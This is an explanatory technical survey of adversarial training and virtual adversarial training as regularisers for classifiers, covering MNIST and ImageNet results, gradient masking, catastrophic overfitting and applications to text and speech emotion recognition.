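# Adversarial training as a regulariser for text classifiers and speech emotion recognition

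## Classifiers, small input changes and the two meanings of robustness

Adversarial training makes small changes to a machine-learning model's inputs that push it towards a wrong answer without changing the right one, then trains the model to give the right answer on the changed inputs. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) is a closely related method that does not need the right answers. It penalises the largest shift in the model's output that a small change to the input can cause. Researchers developed both methods mainly on images, and others then applied them to text and to speech emotion recognition (SER), which classifies the emotion in a voice recording.

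People had two separate reasons to be interested in small input changes. The first is security, since a classifier that such changes can fool is a liability wherever somebody gains by fooling it. The second applies even without an attacker, because training on slightly altered, difficult inputs may also make a classifier better on ordinary ones. Much of the early interest in text and speech was of this second kind.

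### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, the input vector, and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of classes. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give a small example for film reviews. Six numbers describe each review, including the counts of positive and negative words and the logarithm of the review's length. The classifier multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. For their sample review, the total is 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70 for "positive" and 0.30 for "negative". A neural network stacks many such steps, but its input and output have the same form.

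Learning the weights requires a measure of how wrong the classifier is. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. In a worked example from Wellesley College, a probability of 0.86 for the true class gives a loss of 0.15, and a probability of 0.14 gives a loss of 1.97. Training changes the weights in small steps that lower the average loss over a set of labelled examples.

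The goal of training is a low clean error, which is the error rate on unmodified test data, and a low loss on those examples is only a means to it. A large network can overfit, which means that it fits chance patterns in its training data and then does worse on new data. Regularisation covers additions to training that aim to reduce error on unseen data. For example, weight decay penalises large weights, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training.

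Adversarial training and VAT regularise by encouraging local smoothness, meaning that a small change in the input should change the output only slightly. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justify this by the limits of measurement. A digital image with 8 bits per pixel discards everything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to treat two images differently when they differ by less than that. They also compare adversarial training to a labeller who copies each label onto nearby points. On this view, each labelled example covers a small region instead of a single point, which should help most where labels are scarce. However, a region that is too large will extend into another class and mislabel points there.

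### Small changes and how attacks find them

Changing each of the six numbers by at most 0.1 can flip the film-review classifier's answer. If every number moves by the full 0.1 in its most harmful direction, the total falls by 1.19, which is 0.1 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. The total is then −0.357, the probability of "positive" drops from 0.70 to 0.41, and the classifier calls the review negative. The direction of the changes matters a great deal, since only six of the 64 ways to move all six numbers up or down by 0.1 flip the answer. Direction matters even more with thousands of numbers, because well-aimed small changes add up while random ones mostly cancel.

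An input changed in this way, with its correct label intact, is an adversarial example. The limit on the change is the perturbation size, written ε. Its meaning depends on the norm, the rule for measuring the length of a change. The max norm takes the largest change to any single number, so the change above has length 0.1. The Euclidean norm takes the square root of the summed squares, which gives the same change a length of 0.24. The meaning of ε also depends on how the inputs are scaled. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.007 on photographs, the size of the smallest step in an 8-bit image, and 0.25 on handwritten digits, where pixels run from 0 to 1 and people can still read the result. Values of ε from two papers can be compared only when the norm and the scaling match.

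With only six weights, anyone can read off the harmful direction. For a deep network, attackers use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each number changes. A one-step attack uses this gradient once. The best-known example, the fast gradient sign method, moves every number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. On a linear classifier like the one for film reviews, this single step finds the exact worst case. In a deep network, the gradient changes as the input moves, so a multi-step attack takes many small steps, recomputes the gradient at each one, and moves the input back to within ε of the original whenever it goes too far. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard multi-step attack.

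Error under attack, the error rate on test data altered by a stated attack, is therefore only as informative as the attack. A stronger attack within the same ε may find failures that a weaker one missed. A model may also resist an attack only because its gradient has become useless as a guide, a problem called gradient masking. The harmful inputs still exist, but the attack cannot find them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a history of defences that looked good against weak attacks and then failed against stronger ones. One attack it lists defeated several defences by replacing the masked gradient with an approximate one.

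Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses the model's parameters, which are needed to compute a gradient. A black-box attack uses only the model's outputs, either the probabilities or just the predicted class. An attacker without the parameters can still estimate gradients from repeated queries, or build adversarial examples against a substitute model, and these often fool the target model too. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks more practical and justify white-box tests as a way to measure the worst case.

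### How text and speech become vectors

All of this assumes that an input is a vector and that a small change to it gives another meaningful input. This is roughly true of photographs but much less clear for words.

The simplest way to represent a word as numbers is a vector as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. Krishna (2026), in a University of Washington lecture, points out that this makes "motel" and "hotel" as unrelated as any other two words. Every word is equally far from every other, so replacing one word with another is never a small change. Text models instead use word embeddings, learned vectors of real numbers in which words with similar uses tend to lie close together. An embedding can be changed slightly, but the result almost always matches no word. The film-review example has the same problem, since no review contains 2.9 positive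 words.

A perturbed embedding can be used in training, where it only has to produce a useful loss, but a real attacker can't type one into a classifier that accepts text and has to change words or letters instead. Vassilev and colleagues note that this is difficult because text is discrete, whereas images and audio are continuous, and because the altered text has to keep its meaning. A small edit doesn't guarantee that the meaning stays the same. Deleting "not", for example, can reverse the correct label, in which case the result is not an adversarial example.

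A speech recording starts as a waveform, a series of air-pressure measurements, often 16,000 per second. Many systems first convert it into a spectrogram. *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis* (McLoughlin, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps. Software cuts the waveform into overlapping frames of 10 to 30 milliseconds, computes the strength of each frequency in each frame, and stacks the results side by side into a grid of time against frequency. A log-Mel spectrogram also rescales the frequencies to match human hearing and takes the logarithm of the strengths. Older emotion recognisers reduced a whole recording to one vector of summary features, such as the 1,582 statistics of pitch, energy and similar properties that the openSMILE toolkit produces. Recent ones often feed the waveform to a network pretrained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, such as wav2vec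 2.0 or WavLM, and classify its output.

The meaning of a small change depends on which of these vectors it alters. In a waveform, it is faint added noise that a person could in principle play through a loudspeaker. *NCCR* (2025), a paper on detecting adversarial examples, describes such perturbations in speaker recognition as resembling white noise, especially in the silences. A spectrogram looks like a picture, but McLoughlin and colleagues warn that moving a pattern far enough up the frequency axis makes it a different sound, whereas an object moved across a photograph remains the same object. Neighbouring frames also share part of the waveform, so a spectrogram with arbitrary changes may not correspond to any possible recording. The summary vector is even further from anything audible. A perturbation can raise one pitch statistic and lower another that normally rises with it, a combination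 that may not fit any voice. As with embeddings, the change can still be used in training, but this mismatch weakens any claim about attackers.

### Emotion recognition and unweighted accuracy

SER is an obvious candidate for regularisation. Han, Zhang and colleagues noted in *Adversarial Training in Affective Computing and Sentiment Analysis* (2018) that most speech emotion databases held at most ten hours of labelled speech, because emotion is subjective and several people have to label each recording. McLoughlin and colleagues say that models trained on one database commonly do much worse on another.

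The classes are also uneven, which affects how researchers measure accuracy. *SISER* (Choi, Kang and Kim, 2026) uses 5,531 utterances from IEMOCAP, a collection of conversations between pairs of actors: 1,103 angry, 1,636 happy, 1,708 neutral and 1,084 sad. A classifier that labelled every utterance neutral would be right 31% of the time. Unweighted accuracy corrects for this by averaging the recall for each emotion, which is the share of that emotion's recordings that the classifier gets right. The always-neutral classifier has recalls of 100%, 0%, 0% and 0%, so its unweighted accuracy is 25%, the same as random guessing. In a less extreme case, a classifier might recognise 90% of the happy and neutral utterances but only 40% of the angry and sad ones. Its plain accuracy, which SER papers confusingly call weighted accuracy, would be 70%, and its unweighted accuracy would be 65%.

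### Clean error and error under attack

"Robust" has two meanings in this literature that are easily confused. Han and colleagues write that an emotion recogniser depends on its robustness to unseen data, and in the next sentence they discuss adversarial examples. But unseen data are recordings or sentences that people happen to produce, while adversarial examples are inputs that somebody searched for because the model fails on them. Such inputs hardly ever appear in an ordinary test set, so clean error can be very low even when nearly every test input has a failure close to it.

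A training method can therefore lower clean error, error under attack, both or neither. Dropout is a good regulariser and lowers clean error, but Goodfellow and colleagues report that it gives no significant protection against adversarial examples. Their own adversarial training lowered both kinds of error on handwritten digits. It cut the clean error of one network from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached 0.782%. Error under a one-step attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. This second gain was much larger, and neither could have been predicted from the other. Vassilev and colleagues say that adversarial training usually increases resistance to attack but lowers accuracy on clean data. They recommend that anyone proposing a defence should measure both together.

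### Two namesakes

The term "adversarial training" is ambiguous too, because it also covers methods in which the adversary is a second network. Han and colleagues use it for all of these methods and trace it to the generative adversarial network (GAN), which Goodfellow and other co-authors introduced in 2014, the same year as the work on handwritten digits. A GAN aims to produce realistic new data. One network generates artificial samples, another tries to tell them from real ones, and each improves against the other. SER researchers have used GANs to enlarge small training sets, which may reduce clean error, but a GAN is not designed to find the small change that would fool an emotion classifier.

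The other kind of adversarial training removes unwanted information from a model's internal representation. In *SISER*, a recent example, an encoder, wav2vec 2.0, turns speech into a representation, from which a speaker classifier predicts who is talking. Training alternates between improving the speaker classifier and changing the encoder so that the emotion remains recognisable while the speaker classifier's probabilities spread evenly over all the training speakers. On speakers absent from training, Choi and colleagues report an unweighted accuracy of 60.63%, against 56.46% for the same encoder trained without the speaker classifier. (The 62.73% in their conclusion comes from a separate table, whose ten listed results average 59.6%.) This gain is on ordinary recordings of new voices. Choi and colleagues do not alter inputs to make the emotion classifier err, and they do not report its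 error rate under attack.

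## Handwritten digits: training on a mixture of clean and adversarial examples

The first evidence that adversarial examples could lower clean error came from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made adversarial examples by solving a separate optimisation problem for each image. They picked a wrong class and looked for the smallest change, in the Euclidean norm, that would make the network choose that class while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Because an exact solution is too hard to compute for a deep network, they approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that computes many gradients in a row.

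Adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%, while random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits hardly readable, still left it at 51%.

Szegedy and colleagues then trained on adversarial examples. They mixed a pool of these examples into the ordinary training set and continually replaced a random part of the pool with fresh ones. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network of that size with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. However, the gain appeared only when they perturbed the outputs of each layer and trained the layers above on the results. They described the experiment as preliminary. It required a lot of computation because they had to run the optimiser again every time they refreshed the pool. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues wrote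 that this had made extensive experiments difficult, and that the procedure had never beaten dropout on a leading benchmark.

### One gradient in place of a search

Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the search with the fast gradient sign method, which follows from treating the loss as linear. Write J(x) for the loss on an input x with its true label, and ∇J(x) for the gradient of that loss with respect to the input. For a small change η, the loss is roughly linear:

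J(x + η) ≈ J(x) + η · ∇J(x)

The last term is a sum with one product for each number in the input. If the max norm limits the change, each number can move by up to ε regardless of the others, so the sum is largest when every product is as large as possible. That means moving a number up by ε where its gradient is positive and down by ε where it is negative:

η = ε sign(∇J(x))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, and the gradient takes only one backward pass through the network. (A limit on the Euclidean length gives a different answer, the gradient itself rescaled to length ε.)

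The effect of direction is clearer in a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs than in the film-review classifier, which had only six. Suppose every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02 and ε is 0.1. In the worst case, the change to each input lowers the score by 0.002, and the 1,000 changes together lower it by 2.0. A score of 1.5 (a probability of 0.82 for the correct class) falls to −0.5 (a probability of 0.38), and the classifier gets the example wrong.

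Suppose each input still moves by exactly 0.1, but in a random direction. The contributions mostly cancel, and the score typically moves by only about 0.06, which is 0.002 times the square root of 1,000. The probability stays between roughly 0.81 and 0.83. Random noise would have to land about 24 standard deviations from its mean to reverse the answer. The gap between the worst-case change and the typical random change widens as inputs are added, because the first grows in proportion to the number of inputs and the second only with its square root.

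Goodfellow and colleagues found the same effect in a linear classifier trained to distinguish 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean digits and 99% on digits perturbed with the fast gradient sign method at an ε of 0.25.

### The adversarial loss and the L1 penalty

For a linear classifier with two classes, it is possible to write down exactly what training on the worst case does. Let the label y be +1 or −1, let the score be w·x + b, and call m = y(w·x + b) the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. The ordinary cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)). The worst change within ε lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the weights' absolute values. The adversarial loss is therefore:

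log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − m))

(The formula printed by Goodfellow and colleagues has y outside the whole bracket, which is correct for y = +1 but reverses the sign of the penalty for y = −1.)

This resembles L1 regularisation, a form of weight decay that adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss for some constant λ. Both discourage large weights, but the adversarial penalty is inside the logarithm, where a large margin can cancel it.

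In the example above, ‖w‖₁ is 20, so the adversarial penalty reduces the margin by 2.0. This raises the loss from 0.20 to 0.97 at a margin of 1.5, but only from 0.0003 to 0.0025 at a margin of 8. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.1 would add 2.0 to the loss in both cases. Adversarial training therefore largely stops penalising large weights once the classifier is confident enough. If the margin is below ε‖w‖₁, multiplying all the weights by ten doesn't make the classifier confident enough, because the margin and ε‖w‖₁ grow by the same factor.

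By the same formula, adversarial training makes underfitting worse. A classifier that underfits has small margins on many of its training examples, so the penalty never fades and keeps shrinking the weights.

Goodfellow and colleagues also compared adversarial training with an L1 penalty on a deep network for MNIST. Adversarial training worked well with an ε of 0.25. An L1 coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer, a hundred times smaller, was still so strong that training error stayed above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed the network to train but gave no regularisation benefit. They argue that L1 overestimates the damage an attacker can do. With ten classes, for instance, it treats each class's score as if an attacker could perturb it separately, when any change to the image affects all ten scores at once.

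### The mixed objective on MNIST

For deep networks, Goodfellow and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of two losses:

α J(x) + (1 − α) J(x + ε sign(∇J(x)))

They set α to 0.5, so clean and adversarial examples counted equally. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they tried no other value. Each training step computes the input gradient, uses it to build adversarial examples, and then updates the weights to lower the combined loss. The adversarial examples are therefore always built for the current network rather than drawn from a fixed set.

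They tested this mixed objective on a maxout network, a type whose units output the largest of several linear functions, and kept dropout on. Clean error fell from 0.94% to 0.84%, but this is weak evidence of an improvement because the difference is only ten images out of 10,000. When they later trained a larger network five times with different random seeds, four runs had an error of 0.77% and one had 0.83%, so chance alone can account for a difference of six images.

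The larger network gives stronger evidence of regularisation. It had 1,600 units per layer instead of 240, and without adversarial training it overfitted, with an error of 1.14%. With adversarial training, its mean error over the five runs was 0.782%. Part of this gain may come from a new stopping rule, since the researchers chose the length of training by the error on adversarial validation examples, which was still changing after the clean validation error had levelled off. They also note that 0.782% is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of an earlier method that used no adversarial examples.

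Adversarial training cut the error rate under the one-step attack with an ε of 0.25 from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mean confidence in the remaining mistakes was still high, at 81.4%, compared with 97.6% for the network without adversarial training.

Perturbing the pixels usually worked better than perturbing hidden layers, contrary to what Szegedy and colleagues had found. When a hidden unit's output has no upper limit, the network can make that output so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer matters.

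#### Random noise as a control

Adding random noise to training images also encourages local smoothness and takes much less computation than generating adversarial examples, so Goodfellow and colleagues trained two networks this way. For the first, they randomly moved each pixel up or down by ε, and for the second, by a random amount between −ε and ε. Under the one-step attack, the networks had errors of 86.2% and 90.4%, close to the 89.4% of the network trained without noise. They also say that noise did not reproduce the regularising effect, but the only figures they give for these two networks are for error under attack.

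The arithmetic of the linear example explains this. A random change is nearly at right angles to the harmful direction, so it usually barely changes the loss and sometimes lowers it. Training on it teaches the network little. Adversarial training selects, from the same set of permitted changes, those that raise the loss most.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, repeated the comparison on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With an ε of 16/255, accuracy under a one-step attack was 36.7% without adversarial training, about 32% with either of two kinds of noise, and 72.2% with their preferred form of adversarial training.

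#### Clean error in other networks

Adversarial training has improved accuracy on clean examples less reliably than accuracy under attack. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) trained three networks on MNIST with the same objective, α and ε. The two fully connected networks became much worse on clean digits, while the convolutional network hardly changed. Kurakin and colleagues used a similar mixture on ImageNet, with adversarial images making up half of each training batch, and clean error rose slightly.

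| Source | Network and data | Clean error without adversarial training | Clean error with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Maxout, 240 units per layer, MNIST | 0.94% | 0.84% |
| Goodfellow and colleagues | Maxout, 1,600 units per layer, MNIST | 1.14% | 0.782% |
| Nayebi and Ganguli | Fully connected, sigmoid units, MNIST | 2.4% | 7.73% |
| Nayebi and Ganguli | Fully connected, rectified linear units, MNIST | 1.9% | 7.71% |
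| Nayebi and Ganguli | Convolutional, MNIST | 0.65% | 0.68% |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Inception v3, ImageNet | 21.6% | 22.4% |

Kurakin and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits most of the table. A regulariser narrows the gap between training error and test error, but usually raises training error. This helps when a network overfits a small labelled dataset. State-of-the-art ImageNet networks still had high training error, so regularisation could do little to help them and might make them less accurate. They recommend adversarial training when a model is overfitting or when security is a concern.

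The results for the two fully connected networks are harder to explain, because MNIST is small. Nayebi and Ganguli trained these networks only as a baseline for their own method. An ε of 0.25 may have been too large for them, in which case they underfit.

### Label leaking and gradient masking

In the original MNIST experiment, the adversarially trained network had an error of 19.6% on adversarial examples that Goodfellow and colleagues had built against the ordinary network, but only 17.9% on examples built against that adversarially trained network itself. This looks odd in hindsight, because an attacker with full access to a network should do better than one who works from a substitute. Later work found two ways in which one-step training can make a network look more robust than it is.

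#### Label leaking

Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet network on fast gradient sign examples and found that it was more accurate on adversarial images (up to 88.7%) than on clean ones (76.6%). The attack computes its gradient from the true label. Its single step of fixed size leaves a simple, regular pattern in the image, and the network had learned to predict the label from that pattern.

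The effect disappeared with a one-step attack that does not need the true label. This attack moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. Accuracy under it stayed between 72% and 74%, below the accuracy on clean images.

They also went back to the 2014 MNIST network and found that it leaked at most 79 labels out of 10,000. That is less than one percentage point, so label leaking explains very little of the fall from 89.4% to 17.9%.

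#### Gradient masking

The other problem is more serious. One-step training minimises the loss at the point the one-step attack picks, and Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that a flexible network can achieve a low loss there in two ways. It can become robust, so that no change within ε raises the loss by much. It can also mask its gradient, which means that the loss curves so sharply around each example that the gradient there no longer points towards the harmful inputs. The training loss is low in both cases, so training does not favour robustness.

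Tramèr and colleagues trained several networks on MNIST with clean and one-step adversarial examples, using an ε of 0.3 and computing the attack from the predicted class to prevent label leaking. One convolutional network had an error of 3.7% under the one-step attack. The error rose to 17.1% when they took a small random step before computing the gradient, to leave the region near the input where the loss curves sharply. Adversarial examples made with a different network, without access to this one, gave an error of 29.3%. Similarly, an ImageNet network had an error of 26.6% under the plain one-step attack and 64.8% when the random step came first.

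A black-box attack that causes more errors than a white-box one is therefore a warning sign of gradient masking. The 2014 network's error rate was 19.6% under the black-box attack and 17.9% under the white-box attack, which may indicate masking, but the difference is small.

Masking can also arise without adversarial training. Nayebi and Ganguli's method pushes a network's units towards the flat ends of their response curves, and their convolutional network remained 98.45% accurate under the fast gradient sign method. In *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, Brendel and Bethge (2017) showed that the attacks on such networks failed because of numerical limits in computing the gradients. Making the response curves slightly less steep barely changed the units' outputs but gave usable gradients, and the attacks then succeeded.

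*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a single machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking, which can make a model look more robust than it is. Text classifiers can also look more robust than they are, though the usual test for them is to replace whole words.

### Multi-step training

If the trouble is that the one-step attack is a poor stand-in for the worst case, an obvious remedy is a better attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the goal as choosing network weights θ that give the lowest average loss when every example takes its worst permitted change δ:

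minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner problem is the attack, which searches for the adversarial example that maximises the loss. Projected gradient descent from a random starting point approximates this maximum. The outer problem is training, which updates the weights on the resulting example. Unlike the mixed objective, this one has no term for the loss on clean examples.

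This attack is not guaranteed to find the true maximum. To test how much its result depends on the starting point, they restarted it 100,000 times around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. They take this as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better.

On MNIST, training used 40 attack steps of size 0.01 and an ε of 0.3. The network's accuracy was 95.6% under the one-step attack and 89.3% under the strongest attack tested, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. One-step training with a large ε gave no robustness to multi-step attacks. With a small ε, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step finds nearly the same examples as many steps, so one-step training is a reasonable choice because it needs less computation.

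Robustness is also unusually easy to achieve on MNIST. Tramèr and colleagues note that most of its pixels are fully black or white. Rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 kept an ordinary network's error to 11.4% under a multi-step attack, without adversarial training.

Multi-step training did poorly as a regulariser in these experiments. Clean accuracy on MNIST was 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the same network with ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, it was 87.3%, compared with 95.2%, and accuracy under a 20-step attack was only 45.8%. Small networks trained this way sometimes learned nothing and assigned every image to the same class. Mądry and colleagues conclude that separating whole regions around the examples requires a larger network than separating the examples alone.

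### Sudden collapse in one-step training

Multi-step training is slow because each extra step needs another gradient. Wong, Rice and Kolter found in *Fast is better than free* (2020) that one step can be enough if it starts from a random point within ε of the image. On MNIST with an ε of 0.3, this method reached 88.77% accuracy under a strong multi-step attack, compared with 89.90% for multi-step training. Tramèr and colleagues had tried one-step training with a random start and got only 18.0% under a 20-step attack. Wong and colleagues attribute the difference to the earlier method's more restricted starting points and smaller step.

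On CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8/255, training from the unchanged image gave an accuracy of 85.18% on clean data and 0.00% under the multi-step attack. A random start raised these to 85.32% and 44.01%, but too large a step brought accuracy under attack back to zero. The failure came on suddenly during training, and Wong and colleagues named it catastrophic overfitting. They could partly rescue a failing run by checking it against a multi-step attack and stopping early.

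*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that collapse still occasionally happened with a random start. In one experiment, the researchers removed the random start and switched to multi-step training for a few batches whenever a collapse began. This also worked, and they concluded that the key was the ability to recover from collapse. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) still describes collapse as a central obstacle for fast adversarial training and multi-step training as the de facto standard.

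In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) tracked how catastrophic overfitting happens by training a CIFAR-10 network on the plain one-step attack and saving its weights at short intervals. Accuracy under a 10-step attack fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the training data. During 100 batches in the middle of a collapse, this accuracy dropped from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The directions of the one-step and multi-step attacks, which had been similar, became unrelated.

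Pan then compared the collapsed weights with a running average of weights from the same training run. This average had stayed robust. Along the straight line between the two, the training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under the 10-step attack fell by 69% to 77%. Minimising the training loss therefore does almost nothing to move the weights back towards the robust average. The end state is gradient masking. The one-step attack no longer works, so the network is in effect training on clean images, which fits the rise in clean accuracy.

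*SORA* (2026) sorts the many proposed remedies into groups, including random noise and adaptive step sizes. Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever accuracy under the 10-step attack drops on held-out images. When the training loss also kept the outputs for clean and attacked images close together, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without resets and none collapsed with them. Resetting does not prevent collapse in plain one-step training, where the average eventually drifts too.

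Anyone who uses one-step training only to lower clean error could miss such a collapse, because clean accuracy improves as it happens. Testing with a multi-step attack can also fail to reveal it if the attack is too weak. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under a three-step attack rose to 86% while the 10-step attack was defeating the network.

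## Virtual adversarial training: smoothing outputs without labels

Adversarial training needs a label for every example it perturbs, because its attack raises the loss on the true class. Labels are often scarce, as they are in SER. Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a small labelled set and a much larger unlabelled one. *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015) proposed VAT as a way to do this with adversarial perturbations. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to convolutional networks and tested it more thoroughly.

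### The penalty and its "virtual" labels

VAT needs a measure of how much the model's output changes when its input does. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions p and q over the classes y:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y))

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. With two classes, moving the probability of the first class from 0.50 to 0.51 gives a divergence of 0.0002, and moving it to 0.73 gives 0.120.

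Write p(·|x) for the model's output on an input x, and D(r) for the divergence between the outputs before and after a change r:

D(r) = KL( p(·|x) ‖ p(·|x + r) )

The virtual adversarial perturbation, r_vadv, is the change r of Euclidean length at most ε that maximises D(r). VAT minimises the ordinary loss on the labelled examples plus a penalty of α times the average of D(r_vadv) over all inputs, labelled and unlabelled.

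This also lets researchers measure local smoothness. In 2015, Miyato and colleagues defined the "local distributional smoothness" at x as minus D(r_vadv), so a higher value meant a smoother model. In 2017 they dropped the minus sign but kept the name, so lower values in their later graphs mean a smoother model.

Adversarial training fits the same formula. Replacing p(·|x) with a distribution that puts all its probability on the true class turns D(r) into the cross-entropy loss at x + r. VAT instead uses the model's current output as a "virtual" label, which contains a probability for each class. If the model gives an image 70% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", VAT trains it to give the same probabilities for nearby images.

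Miyato and colleagues justify the substitution by saying that the model's output should be close to the true distribution when there are many labelled examples. The argument is weakest when there are few, which is when people mostly want semi-supervised learning.

### Finding the perturbation

The one-step attack from adversarial training does not work here. D(r) is zero at r = 0 and never negative, so r = 0 is a minimum. The gradient there is therefore zero and cannot be used to find the worst direction.

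The next term in the Taylor expansion does:

D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of D at r = 0, and it describes how sharply D curves upwards in each direction. D curves most sharply along the leading eigenvector u, the direction that H stretches most, by a factor equal to the eigenvalue λ₁. Among all changes of length ε, the approximation is therefore largest at r = εu, where it equals ½ε²λ₁.

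Computing u directly is too slow. For a digit of 784 pixels, H has 614,656 entries, and the time to find its eigenvectors grows with the cube of the number of pixels. Power iteration instead starts with a random direction d, multiplies it by H, rescales the result to length 1 and repeats. Each multiplication stretches the part of d that lies along u more than any other part, so d turns towards u unless it started at right angles to it.

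Even the product Hd can be had without building H. A Hessian describes how the gradient changes, so the difference between two nearby gradients approximates it:

Hd ≈ (∇D(ξd) − ∇D(0)) / ξ = ∇D(ξd) / ξ

Here ξ is a tiny number, 10⁻⁶ in the 2017 experiments. The second gradient is zero, and the division by ξ doesn't matter because the next step rescales the vector. So one power iteration needs only one gradient, computed a tiny random step away from the input.

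A full training step works like this:

1. Compute the model's output on each input and hold it fixed as the virtual label (one forward pass).
2. Draw a random direction d of length 1 for each input.
3. Compute the output at x + ξd, its divergence from the virtual label, and the gradient of that divergence with respect to the perturbation (one forward and one backward pass).
4. Rescale this gradient to length ε. The result is the approximate r_vadv.
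5. Compute the output at x + r_vadv, its divergence from the virtual label, and the gradient with respect to the weights (one forward and one backward pass).
6. Add α times this gradient to the gradient of the ordinary loss on the labelled examples (one more backward pass), and update the weights.

(The algorithm printed in the 2017 paper leaves ε out of step 4, although the equations before it include it.)

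The total is three forward and three backward passes when both terms use the same examples, compared with one of each in ordinary training. Each extra power iteration adds another forward and backward pass.

Step 5 treats both the virtual label and the perturbation as constants, although both depend on the weights. Miyato and colleagues first tried to include the perturbation's dependence on the weights, but its derivative was so volatile that the regularisation stopped working. Holding the virtual label constant improved results further.

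Miyato and colleagues found that one power iteration was enough in their experiments. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, test error was 14.18% with one iteration, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They infer that the largest eigenvalue of H was much larger than the second, but warn that this may not hold for other models and datasets. The small number of classes also helps, because with ten classes H has curvature in at most nine directions, however many pixels the image has.

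### A worked example with two inputs

For a logistic classifier with two inputs and weights (3, 4), the weight vector has length 5, so a perturbation of length ε = 0.2 can change the score by at most 1. If p is the probability of the first class, the Hessian is p(1 − p) times the matrix with rows (9, 12) and (12, 16). Its leading eigenvector is (0.6, 0.8), the direction of the weights, and its other eigenvalue is zero. One power iteration therefore finds the right direction from almost any starting vector. Multiplying (1, 0) by the Hessian gives a multiple of (9, 12), which normalises to (0.6, 0.8), and scaling this by ε gives the perturbation (0.12, 0.16).

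For a logistic classifier with weights θ, the approximate penalty is:

½ p(1 − p) ε² ‖θ‖²

In this example ε²‖θ‖² is 1, so the penalty is half of p(1 − p). At a probability of 0.5, it is 0.125, close to the exact value of 0.120. At 0.99, it is about 0.005. (The exact value there is 0.007 for a change towards the decision boundary and 0.004 for a change away from it, a difference that the second-order approximation cannot register.)

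With the same weights, the penalty is about 25 times as large for an input on the decision boundary as for one that the classifier classifies with 99% confidence, even though the two inputs can be as little as 0.92 apart. Training can lower the penalty by shrinking the weights, so that the output changes more gradually everywhere, but the labelled examples limit this because the classifier needs large weights to classify them confidently. Training can also move the boundary to where there are fewer inputs, which is how unlabelled data help.

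If an unlabelled input has a probability of 0.70, its perturbed probability is equally likely to be 0.86 or 0.46, because the sign of the perturbation depends on the random start. Training pulls either value back towards 0.70, and the pull on the score is proportional to the gap. The gap is 0.24 on the side nearer the decision boundary and 0.16 on the other, so on average the update raises the probability around the input and pushes the boundary further away. For an input at exactly 0.5, the two pulls on the boundary cancel and the penalty only flattens the output.

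With many unlabelled inputs, the decision boundary tends to end up in a gap between clusters. Miyato and colleagues demonstrate this with eight labelled and 1,000 unlabelled points in a plane. Early in training, the boundary ran through the clusters, where the penalty was high. Later, the predictions spread outwards from the labelled points until each cluster had a single class. This result is correct only if the classes form separate clusters.

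### Gradients, curvature and measured smoothness

The VAT penalty is roughly ½ε²λ₁, so it penalises the largest curvature of the divergence around each input. It is also close to a gradient penalty. With two classes, λ₁ equals ‖∇p‖²/(p(1 − p)), where ∇p is the gradient of the probability with respect to the input, so the penalty is larger when the probability changes steeply.

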